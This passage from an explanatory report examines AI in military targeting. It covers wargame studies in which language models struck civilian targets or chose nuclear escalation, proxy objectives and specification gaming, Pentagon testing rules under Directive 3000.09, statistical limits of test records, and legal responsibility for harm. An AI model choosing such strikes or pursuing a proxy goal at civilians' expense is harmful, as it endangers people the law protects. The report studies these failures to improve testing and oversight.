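The strikes were also clustered. Gemini's average implies 27 civilian strikes in total, all in five of its 30 simulations. If the strikes had occurred independently, about 18 simulations would have had at least one. LLaMA also averaged about five civilian strikes in each simulation that had any. The models therefore differed mainly in how often simulations had any civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those simulations had.

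One possible reason is that every country reads about earlier public strikes in its next briefing, and may retaliate or copy them. Another is that some simulations became more violent in every respect. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding an invented hospital strike to the history of some simulations and comparing them with otherwise identical ones.

Drinkall had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show whether officers given the same options would have done better. The tests also used public models, which may behave differently from versions adapted for military use.

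### Newer models in nuclear crises

OpenAI, Google and Meta have since replaced all three models, so the ranking is a poor guide to their current products. Several 2026 studies tested newer models, mostly on nuclear decisions, and found that some also escalate readily.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, and a rule simulating accidents escalated this to all-out war. GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets, whereas Gemini threatened the other side's cities.

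Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in about 8% to 22%. They put each question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, so a planner who asked again could easily have received different advice.

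Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because one study counted individual answers and the other counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would have included it. The rest probably comes from differences in models and scenarios, and from each side in Payne's games reacting to the other's earlier moves.

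Other benchmarks test models on the law directly. In *WARBENCH* (2026), which covers 136 military scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% for legal compliance and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 31%. Refusing to answer was a poor sign of lawfulness, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more questions than Claude but scored lower, at 85%, on those it answered. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, and also reported critical gaps.

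### Whether this counts as pursuing a proxy

The AlphaDogfight agents flew head-on at their opponents because the simulator had rewarded them for it. Drinkall's models received no reward for a strike and did not learn from one simulation to the next, so their strikes on civilian targets were not specification gaming in that simulation. Their training had used text prediction and human raters' approval as proxies for usefulness and harmlessness, but nobody had chosen those proxies to represent lawful targeting.

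The models may have been optimising their country's resource figures, which they received each day. Drinkall does not explain how each strike changed those figures, and leaves analysis of the models' written reasons to later research. On the present evidence, the civilian strikes are better described as emergent behaviour under distribution shift, because the task was far from anything the models' developers had trained them to do.

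A prompt can also introduce a proxy objective. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising a country whose leadership "expects you to WIN". Unlike its opponent, the country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians. A model that followed this objective perfectly would launch, so the fault would lie in the objective, as it did with the boat that circled for points. Drinkall's prompt does not state a goal precisely enough to determine what a model that followed it perfectly would do.

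### The prompt, the training text and the menu

Touchent's results show that the stated goal can change what a model does. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when the country was losing and could win only by launching, but never when the country was about to win anyway. GPT-5.2 launched in every run in both situations, so the goal alone doesn't determine the choice.

A deadline may have a similar effect. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. The two sets of games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Drinkall's models could also see that the 14 days were running out, which might account for some of the late rise in civilian strikes, but the growing record of violence in their briefings is an equally plausible cause.

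Drinkall's three models behaved differently with the same instructions and the same menu, which is the best evidence that training matters. It is harder to tell which part of training was responsible. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 two English prompts that differed only in whether they told it to reason in English or Japanese. In the scenario where victory was already certain, it launched in 93% of the English runs and 37% of the Japanese ones. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. This is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the training data, and five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

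Payne also suggests that the models may have absorbed Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and that human ratings may have made GPT-5.2 more cautious when it faced no deadline. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the second hypothesis.

Drinkall warns that a menu half full of strikes may have encouraged aggression. The menu certainly made civilian strikes easy, since a model only had to name one. But if the models had chosen all 252 actions at random from the 29 options other than messages, each simulation would have contained about 43 civilian strikes. LLaMA made 3.47 per simulation, about a twelfth as many, so it was mostly avoiding them. Random choice also wouldn't explain why civilian strikes became more common towards the end.

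Jensen and colleagues tested their fixed menu of answers by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 19% of answers to questions on escalation and 39% of answers to other questions. Of the 40 alternatives the models proposed, 28 were close to the same model's usual choice from the original menu, eight were more restrained or cooperative, and four were more forceful. The fixed menu had therefore distorted some answers, but not most.

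Adding peaceful options doesn't ensure that a model will use them. Payne's menu of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in 21 games, even when it was losing.

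## Testing learned weapons before use

The Department of Defense's main rules for testing weapons that choose their own targets are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The current version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once active, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The rules apply to both learned and rule-based weapons.

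The directive requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it relies heavily on testing to show that a weapon will do what they expect. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the rewrite.

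### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Every weapon under the directive must go through verification, validation and realistic testing. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that a system built to that specification does what its users need. A recogniser that matches its labels perfectly could pass verification even if the labels were wrong, so only validation could catch the fault.

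Testers must try the weapon in realistic surroundings against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later changes to the weapon require further tests to show that its safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for retesting, which helps guard against distribution shift.

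The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Tests must "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, whereas the 2012 version said "ensure". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war.

The commander's intent partly determines what counts as a failure. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. If a headquarters intends to attack everyone a database lists as an "operative", it is debatable whether killing a rescue worker on that list would count as an unintended engagement.

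Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve the weapon again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

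| System | Testing under the directive | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon that attacks people | Yes | Yes |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| Supervised autonomous defence of a base, ship or vehicle against incoming weapons | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment | Yes | No |
| Cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones | No | No |
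| Software that is not part of a weapon system | No | No |

The exemption for supervised defence appears to cover much of what Patriot and Aegis do in their automatic modes. The last row probably matters more for civilians. The directive covers recognition software inside a weapon, because it defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that point out possible targets to an operator. But it most likely doesn't cover a separate platform that recommends targets to a headquarters, such as the Maven Smart System or a program like Lavender. Other Pentagon policies cover such software, but this directive is strictest about a type of weapon that has caused little documented harm. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points to the more basic difficulty that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

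### Whether the rules changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up military use of AI but also calls for rigorous testing. A week later, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, expressing concern about a rapid revision and asking what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing.

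The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan. On 16 September, after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as the rule in force. No news reports of a new version seem to have appeared by early December. The Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes that doctrine as envisaging "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

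Trump's order also gave officials until about 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some the designers did not plan for. A single accuracy figure can hide the difference. The recogniser that used shade was reliable on its training photographs but not at all robust.

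Congress may write some of the testing rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting a defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and set criteria for tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also create a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that the services could learn from each other's mistakes. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described it.

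### Who does the testing

Developers and their military customers run developmental tests while they build a weapon. Operational tests come later, with ordinary troops in conditions close to combat. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental tests and recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. It also recommends runtime assurance, such as the X-62A's safety filter, and cognitive instrumentation, which records what the system perceived and decided as well as what it did.

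An independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational testing. Congress created it in 1983 because it doubted the services' reports on their weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to about 45. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill, however, would give the office the job of checking autonomous weapons.

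Some of the testing may move to newer organisations. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force that would handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. If superiors judge the task force by how many systems it deploys, its testers will have a reason to pass them.

Three Pentagon memoranda of 9 January 2026 set out an "AI-first" agenda to be carried out at "wartime speed", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One project, Swarm Forge, is a competition to "discover, test and scale" new ways of fighting with AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”*. A competition like this can identify tactics that win, but it will show which tactics endanger civilians only if the judges score for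 that danger.

Government auditors have since found gaps in oversight. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The auditors also found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The council meant to share solutions between services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

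Britain's nearest equivalent to Directive 3000.09 is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that its Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry and armed forces, so it applies to a program that ranks targets even when the program is not part of a weapon. This fills the biggest gap in the American directive, at least on paper. JSP 936 also requires each major part of the organisation to have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks and plan testing for the system's whole life.

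### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The upper limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

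| Trials, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The X-62A's safety filter passed 14 tests, some of them deliberately hard, but 14 passes alone can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in five. At ten minutes each, 30,000 live trials would take 208 days of non-stop testing.

Even one failure in 10,000 may be too many. Delta reportedly helps find 2,000 or more targets each day. If one in 10,000 of those were a civilian object, the software would mark a civilian object for attack about every five days.

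The trials also have to be independent. A recogniser might process 30,000 video frames from 100 flights without a mistake. But frames from the same flight show much the same vehicles in the same light, so the recogniser may get all of a flight's frames right or all of them wrong. In that case the army has only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 3%.

An average can hide a failure that affects only one kind of object. If ambulances make up 1% of the vehicles in a test of 30,000, the test includes only 300 of them. If the weapon attacks none of them, the result shows that it would attack fewer than 1 ambulance in 100. To show fewer than 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 ambulances, or three million vehicles if they kept the same mix. They would need far fewer vehicles if they added ambulances on purpose, but they can do this only for dangers they have thought of.

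None of these limits applies to conditions that the tests left out. If the army tested in summer and the enemy attacks in snow, the 30,000 trials are not reliable evidence of the failure rate there. An enemy can also look for conditions that cause failures and create them, which makes the failure rate in war higher than in any random sample. And when engineers retrain the software, the old trials are evidence about a model that the army no longer uses.

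### Why matching the labels is not enough

The calculation assumes that somebody knows which trials the weapon failed. In a typical test of a recogniser, an output passes if it matches the label. The test labels come from the same people and definitions as the training labels, so the test cannot reveal a faulty label.

Suppose annotators marked 1,000 people in drone footage as combatants because crews had attacked them, but 100 of these people were villagers. A recogniser that labels all 1,000 as combatants scores 100% against the annotators' labels, while one that correctly separates the 100 villagers from the 900 combatants scores 90%. The army would choose the first, which repeats the annotators' mistakes. The first recogniser would also have scored 100% if all 1,000 people had been combatants, so the army can't tell from the score whether the labels are correct.

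Checking the labels takes far fewer cases than proving that failures are rare. If one label in ten is wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain at least one error about 96% of the time. If investigators checked 300 labels and found no mistakes, they could estimate that the error rate is below 1%.

The truth about each case is hard to establish. A second annotator who watches the same video will tend to make the same mistakes, much as the second Patriot battery in 2003 repeated the first one's error. An independent check needs other evidence, such as identity documents or interviews on the ground, and a written definition of "combatant" that follows the law. For many people killed in strikes, nobody has that evidence. Investigators should record those cases as unknown, because dropping them from the sample would make the remaining labels look more reliable than they are.

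### What each test method can expose

The four routes to a wrong target need different tests. The table covers the main methods.

| Method | Label proxy | Shortcut feature | Misspecified reward | Organisation counting the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from another theatre | Only with better labels | Yes, if the shortcut stops working there | No | No |
| Altered backgrounds | No | Yes, in the part altered | No | No |
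| Independent relabelling | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Attribution maps | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Automated search for failures | Only with better labels | Yes | Yes, with a separate measure of harm | No |
| Simulation with civilians present | No | Sometimes | Yes, with a separate measure of harm | Only if real staff take part |
| Monitoring in use | Yes, if investigators find out who was hit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

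Testing on data from another theatre is the simplest way to catch a shortcut. A large drop in accuracy reveals a problem but not its cause, as with the Air Force program that failed when several conditions changed at once. If accuracy holds up, the recogniser may still rely on a clue that happens to work in both theatres. For an agent trained by reward, testing in a new theatre can also expose goal misgeneralisation.

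Testers can find out more precisely what a recogniser uses by altering the backgrounds of images, as researchers did with the MSTAR images. This method does not need correct labels. If the new images look natural, the recogniser's answer should stay the same when only the background changes, so any change of answer is a warning, whichever answer was right.

An attribution map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced the output. If the map highlights the grass instead of the tank, engineers know to check whether the model is relying on the background. But maps can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular methods produced almost the same map after they replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. A map also can't expose a label proxy. If annotators labelled rescue workers as operatives, the map will highlight the rescue worker, just as it would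 if the label were correct. Maps are therefore best for suggesting which backgrounds to alter in tests.

In an automated search, a program varies the conditions in a simulator, such as weather, speed and the position of bystanders, and keeps making changes that bring the weapon closer to failure. Engineers have used this approach to test software that prevents aircraft collisions. It can find a rare failure much sooner than random trials would, though it doesn't show how often the failure will occur in use. Testers also have to define failure separately from the reward. In AlphaDogfight, a search for low scores would have missed the near-collisions, because Heron's agent was winning. Testers would have found them by searching for flights with a high score and less than 500 feet between the aircraft.

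Simulations that include civilians work in a similar way. The simulator tracks the position of every civilian, including those the agent's cameras miss, so testers can compare the harm the reward recorded with the harm that occurred. If the two differ, the reward is at fault. But simulated civilians behave as the programmers expected, and may never run towards a wounded relative or shelter in an abandoned truck. For a language model, testers also have to vary the instructions, because changes in instructions made a large difference in the crisis games.

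Testing the software alone cannot expose a headquarters that demands too many targets. Testers would have to run an exercise that combines the analysts, the software and the demand for targets. They could ask the analysts for 300 target vehicles from an area that contains 100 military ones, and see whether they refuse or lower the threshold. Operational testing is the natural place for this because it already involves ordinary troops.

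Monitoring a system in use can expose all four routes, but only after the system has started making decisions in a war, and only if somebody records the outcome. American capacity for such monitoring has shrunk. According to Military Times, a Pentagon inspector general's review released in May found that the department had ended funding for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

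### Legal review and retraining

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Those that need senior approval get a preliminary review before development and another before fielding.

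Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one does for blinding lasers. They also consider whether it causes needless suffering and whether troops can direct it at a specific military objective. For a rifle, that last question depends mostly on accuracy. For a learned weapon, it depends on what the software treats as a military objective, so lawyers have to rely on test results. If those results measure agreement with faulty labels, the legal review will have the same fault. A lawyer who reads that a weapon identifies combatants with 99% accuracy should ask who labelled the test data, on what evidence and by what definition of a combatant.

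Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews. It also doesn't settle whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". A state that decides it isn't can adopt such software without an Article 36 review.

Retraining raises the harder problem of deciding when a modified weapon counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal weapons reviews includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Reviewers can compare a rule-based weapon's old and new code line by line, but retraining may change millions of parameters without changing any code.

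Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a change to a weapon is substantial. Suppose a weapon's recogniser gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right, and engineers retrain it. The new version corrects 300 of the old mistakes but makes 200 new ones, so its accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. If most of the new mistakes are ambulances classified as targets, the weapon has become more dangerous to people whom the law specially protects.

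Reviewers could instead run the old and retrained versions on the same images, including plenty of ambulances, schools and surrendering soldiers, and examine every case where the results differ. A new review would be necessary if the retrained version attacked something protected that the old one had left alone. A change in the labels should also trigger a review, even if the software stays the same, because a broader definition of "operative" changes whom the weapon attacks.

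Frequent retraining will strain the review of learned weapons. The directive requires AI weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, which helps them correct dangerous mistakes but also creates more versions to review. Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026, calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it also forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk". Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon had issued a corrected copy by 10 November. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer, but it is very little time to find out what a retrained recogniser has started to mistake for a drone.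 Officials who treat retraining as routine maintenance could also skip the repeat safety review.

### Whether testing can be enough

People who think testing can suffice argue, with good reason, that a learned weapon only has to fail less often than the soldiers and unguided bombs armies already use, which also kill civilians by mistake. If a trained operator misidentifies one vehicle in 50, about 150 independent trials without a failure would be enough to show that the software is no worse than the operator in the same conditions. Testers can run many more trials inexpensively with stored images.

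Commanders can also limit a weapon to conditions close to those in the tests. A weapon that attacks only warships, in a fixed area of open sea and for one hour, will encounter far fewer situations that the tests did not cover than one that attacks people in a town. Directive 3000.09 already requires designs that keep attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or that stop and ask the operator if they cannot. Warships are also easy to label correctly, because their status seldom depends on the intentions of anyone aboard.

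The opposing argument is strongest for weapons that attack people. A test needs known correct answers, and a person's legal status may depend on whether he is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender at that moment. Proportionality is even harder to test, because whether the expected harm to a family is excessive depends on the military advantage that day. The same strike on their house could be lawful one day and unlawful the next. Two experienced commanders may disagree about it, and no measurement would settle which of them was right.

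Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told a congressional hearing in September that small changes in the input to learned software can produce substantially different outputs. Passing a test on one image is therefore only limited evidence that the software will pass on a similar one. This is a reason not to trust a small test set. But the problem applies to warships as well as people, so it doesn't show that testing is hopeless.

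On balance, testing can justify using a learned weapon against military equipment in narrow, well-sampled conditions, if investigators have checked the labels independently. It can't justify using a weapon that decides which people to attack, at least while nobody can supply reliable answers to score it against. Tests can still rule out such a weapon. One attack on a clearly surrendering soldier in a trial of 50 would be enough reason to stop.

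A human operator is the usual safeguard against failures that tests miss, and can help a good deal. If software wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 1,000 and the operator rejects 90% of those mistakes, only one vehicle in 10,000 remains wrongly marked. But the operator often has the same blurred picture that the software used. If that picture misleads the operator too, and they reject only 30% of the mistakes, the figure rises to seven in 10,000. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing. Testers should therefore measure the operator's rejection rate too, by inserting wrong recommendations into an exercise run at the pace of a real operation. They should use mistakes the software has made before, since an operator will easily spot a random error such as a tank label on an empty field.

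## Who answers for harm under written rules and under learned behaviour

After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could read the criteria Patriot had applied. If a learned recogniser had made the same mistake, they would have found millions of parameters that nobody had set by hand. Some philosophers argue that in such a case nobody deserves blame for the deaths.

However, blame is only one way of answering for a death. A court can punish a crime, an army can discipline a careless officer, and a government can pay compensation even when nobody deserves blame. An argument that rules out punishment may not rule out discipline or compensation.

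### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. His examples were civilian, such as a lift that works out for itself how to serve its passengers. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). The core of it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they controlled it or could have foreseen it.
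2. Nobody controls what a learned system does in a particular case, and nobody can foresee it.
3. So nobody is responsible for what it does in that case.

Matthias based the claim about foresight on how engineers make these machines. A programmer who writes a rule decides how the machine will respond, but an engineer who trains a network only sets up the conditions for learning. If the machine keeps learning after it is sold, its behaviour also depends on what it encounters in use. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

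Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it would sometimes choose badly, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow's moral premise was that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such an aircraft would be wrong.

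He stipulated in his example that the aircraft made no targeting error and killed the soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take resources. In the documented military cases, by contrast, people died because of misread data, faulty labels, old records and human decisions about acceptable harm.

### What someone has to foresee

Nobody can predict everything a learned weapon will do, but people are often responsible for harm even when they didn't foresee the particular act. If a dog has bitten several people and a man lets it loose in a playground, he is to blame for the next bite even though he couldn't have said which child it would attack.

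Suppose a commander uses a weapon for 500 attacks, knowing that it picks the wrong target 2% of the time. On average, ten attacks will hit the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the chance of no errors in 500 attacks is about 1 in 24,000. The commander can't say which attacks will go wrong, but can foresee that some will. An artillery officer is in much the same position, because shells scatter around the point of aim.

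Artillery scatter is stable and well measured, while a learned weapon's error rate may change in a new place. A defender of the gap could cite this difference, but a commander who knows that the army tested the weapon only in summer also knows that the 2% error rate may not hold in snow. The commander can answer for the choice to use a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

If the developer concealed a bad test result, most of the blame belongs to the developer. If everyone tested carefully and still missed a shortcut the system had learned, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as when a well-made fuse fails. The main question is whether a weapon's selection of a target is more like a soldier's decision or a fuse's failure. Today's recognisers are more like the fuse, because they don't act for reasons. The comparison is less convincing for a language model that plans attacks and writes out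 a justification for each one.

The blame may also seem out of proportion to the harm. Two commanders might take the same 2% risk, but only one might kill the passengers of an ambulance. If blame depends on the risk taken, both deserve the same amount, which may seem very small compared with the deaths. This is probably the strongest part of the gap argument as applied to current weapons, but the same problem arises in every risky activity, including driving.

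How foreseeable an error was also depends on its cause. Anyone who knew that the label "operative" covered rescue workers could have foreseen that they would appear on the target list. A headquarters that demands more military vehicles than an area contains can foresee that some of the vehicles nominated will be civilian. An undiscovered shortcut is harder to foresee. Engineers know that shortcuts are common but may have no way of knowing that their model treats a hood and gloves as a sign of a combatant. The gap argument is therefore strongest for shortcuts and misgeneralised goals that competent testing missed.

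Responsibility for harm is often spread across too many people. One person defines the label, another sets the threshold, a headquarters sets the quota and an analyst approves the result, and each can say that the harm would not have happened without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It also arose under written rules, in the Tornado case, but learned systems make it worse by adding annotators and data suppliers.

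### What commanders answer for

The law of war places its duties on the people who plan and order attacks. A commander who launches a weapon without finding out how it behaves in the conditions at hand may already have failed to take feasible precautions before the weapon selects a target. In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt similarly argued that a human can be responsible for a weapon without controlling each engagement.

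The doctrine of command responsibility is of limited use when a learned weapon causes harm, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine can't commit one. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The "should have known" standard would otherwise suit cases involving a badly tested weapon. Without a subordinate's crime, prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own decision to use the weapon.

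Military discipline has a lower threshold than criminal law. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military took administrative action against 16 service members, including reprimands and removal from command. It brought no criminal charges, and said that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. No learned system chose the hospital, so machine learning does not explain why the mistake led to no criminal convictions.

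### When a known error rate might be a crime

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. The crime is complete even if nobody dies. The prosecutor must prove that the accused launched the attack and intended civilians to be its target.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification, is enough for criminal liability. The general rule in the ICC's statute requires intent and knowledge, and a person who knows that a consequence will occur "in the ordinary course of events" counts as intending it. In the Bemba case in 2009, ICC judges read this as excluding recklessness. Additional Protocol I prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians, which includes doing so recklessly, according to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary. The UN tribunal for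 the former Yugoslavia agreed in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo.

The legal scholar Marta Bo examined this crime in relation to autonomous weapons in 2021. The dispute is about recklessness, because few commanders will want a weapon to kill civilians but many may know that it sometimes does. If the crime covers recklessness, a court could convict a commander who used a weapon despite a dangerously high error rate. If it requires intent or near certainty, that commander will probably go free.

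In the example of 500 attacks and a 2% error rate, a prosecutor could argue that the commander was practically certain to hit civilians. The defence could answer that the commander had good grounds to think each target was lawful. The result would depend partly on whether the court looked at each attack or at the whole campaign. Even certainty might not be enough to convict, because the law distinguishes between expecting civilians to die and making them the target. It permits some attacks that commanders know will kill bystanders, subject to proportionality.

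A good practical argument for including recklessness is that, without it, a commander who never asks about a weapon's error rate could be safer in court than one who measures it. But the law sets no error rate above which using a weapon is reckless, and a crime this vague might discourage commanders from using a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

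A faulty label can create a different kind of case. Suppose an officer knows that a list of "operatives" includes rescue workers, and relies on it to attack a man he knows is a rescue worker. The officer intends to attack him and is not taking a chance on who the man is. His defence would be that he thought rescue workers on the Hamas payroll were lawful targets. That is a mistake about the law, which excuses a crime only in narrow circumstances. Knowingly using a bad definition could therefore be easier to prosecute than using a system with a higher rate of random error.

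Many cases would never reach the ICC. Israel, Russia and the United States have not joined it, although the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on the territory of its members, including Palestine and Ukraine.

### Payment by states and negligence by developers

A state can owe reparation even if no individual committed a crime. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. An army's attack is attributable to the state whether or not anyone could predict what the weapon would do, so the weapon's unpredictability creates no gap in state responsibility.

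But a breach is still necessary. If an army takes every feasible precaution and makes an honest mistake, it may have broken no rule, and the victims may have no claim. In 2016 Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy she called "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons even if nobody had acted wilfully. She later extended the idea to lawful acts that harm civilians, whatever weapon is used.

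Her proposal would help victims and give states a financial reason to test their weapons. It wouldn't identify anyone who deserves blame, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. No international court has general power to hear such claims. Victims would also need evidence of who attacked them, which people near Jamaame in Somalia still lack.

Developers can be negligent without foreseeing the particular mistake their software makes, because negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm. A company that sells a recogniser for use in towns without testing it on ambulances has probably been careless, even though it can't predict which ambulance the software will misclassify.

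American law can protect military contractors from lawsuits. In 1992 an appeals court dismissed a case that relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. The court relied on a rule that protects the government from claims arising out of combat, and extended it to the companies. The US Supreme Court had created another defence in 1988, in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which protects a military contractor if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

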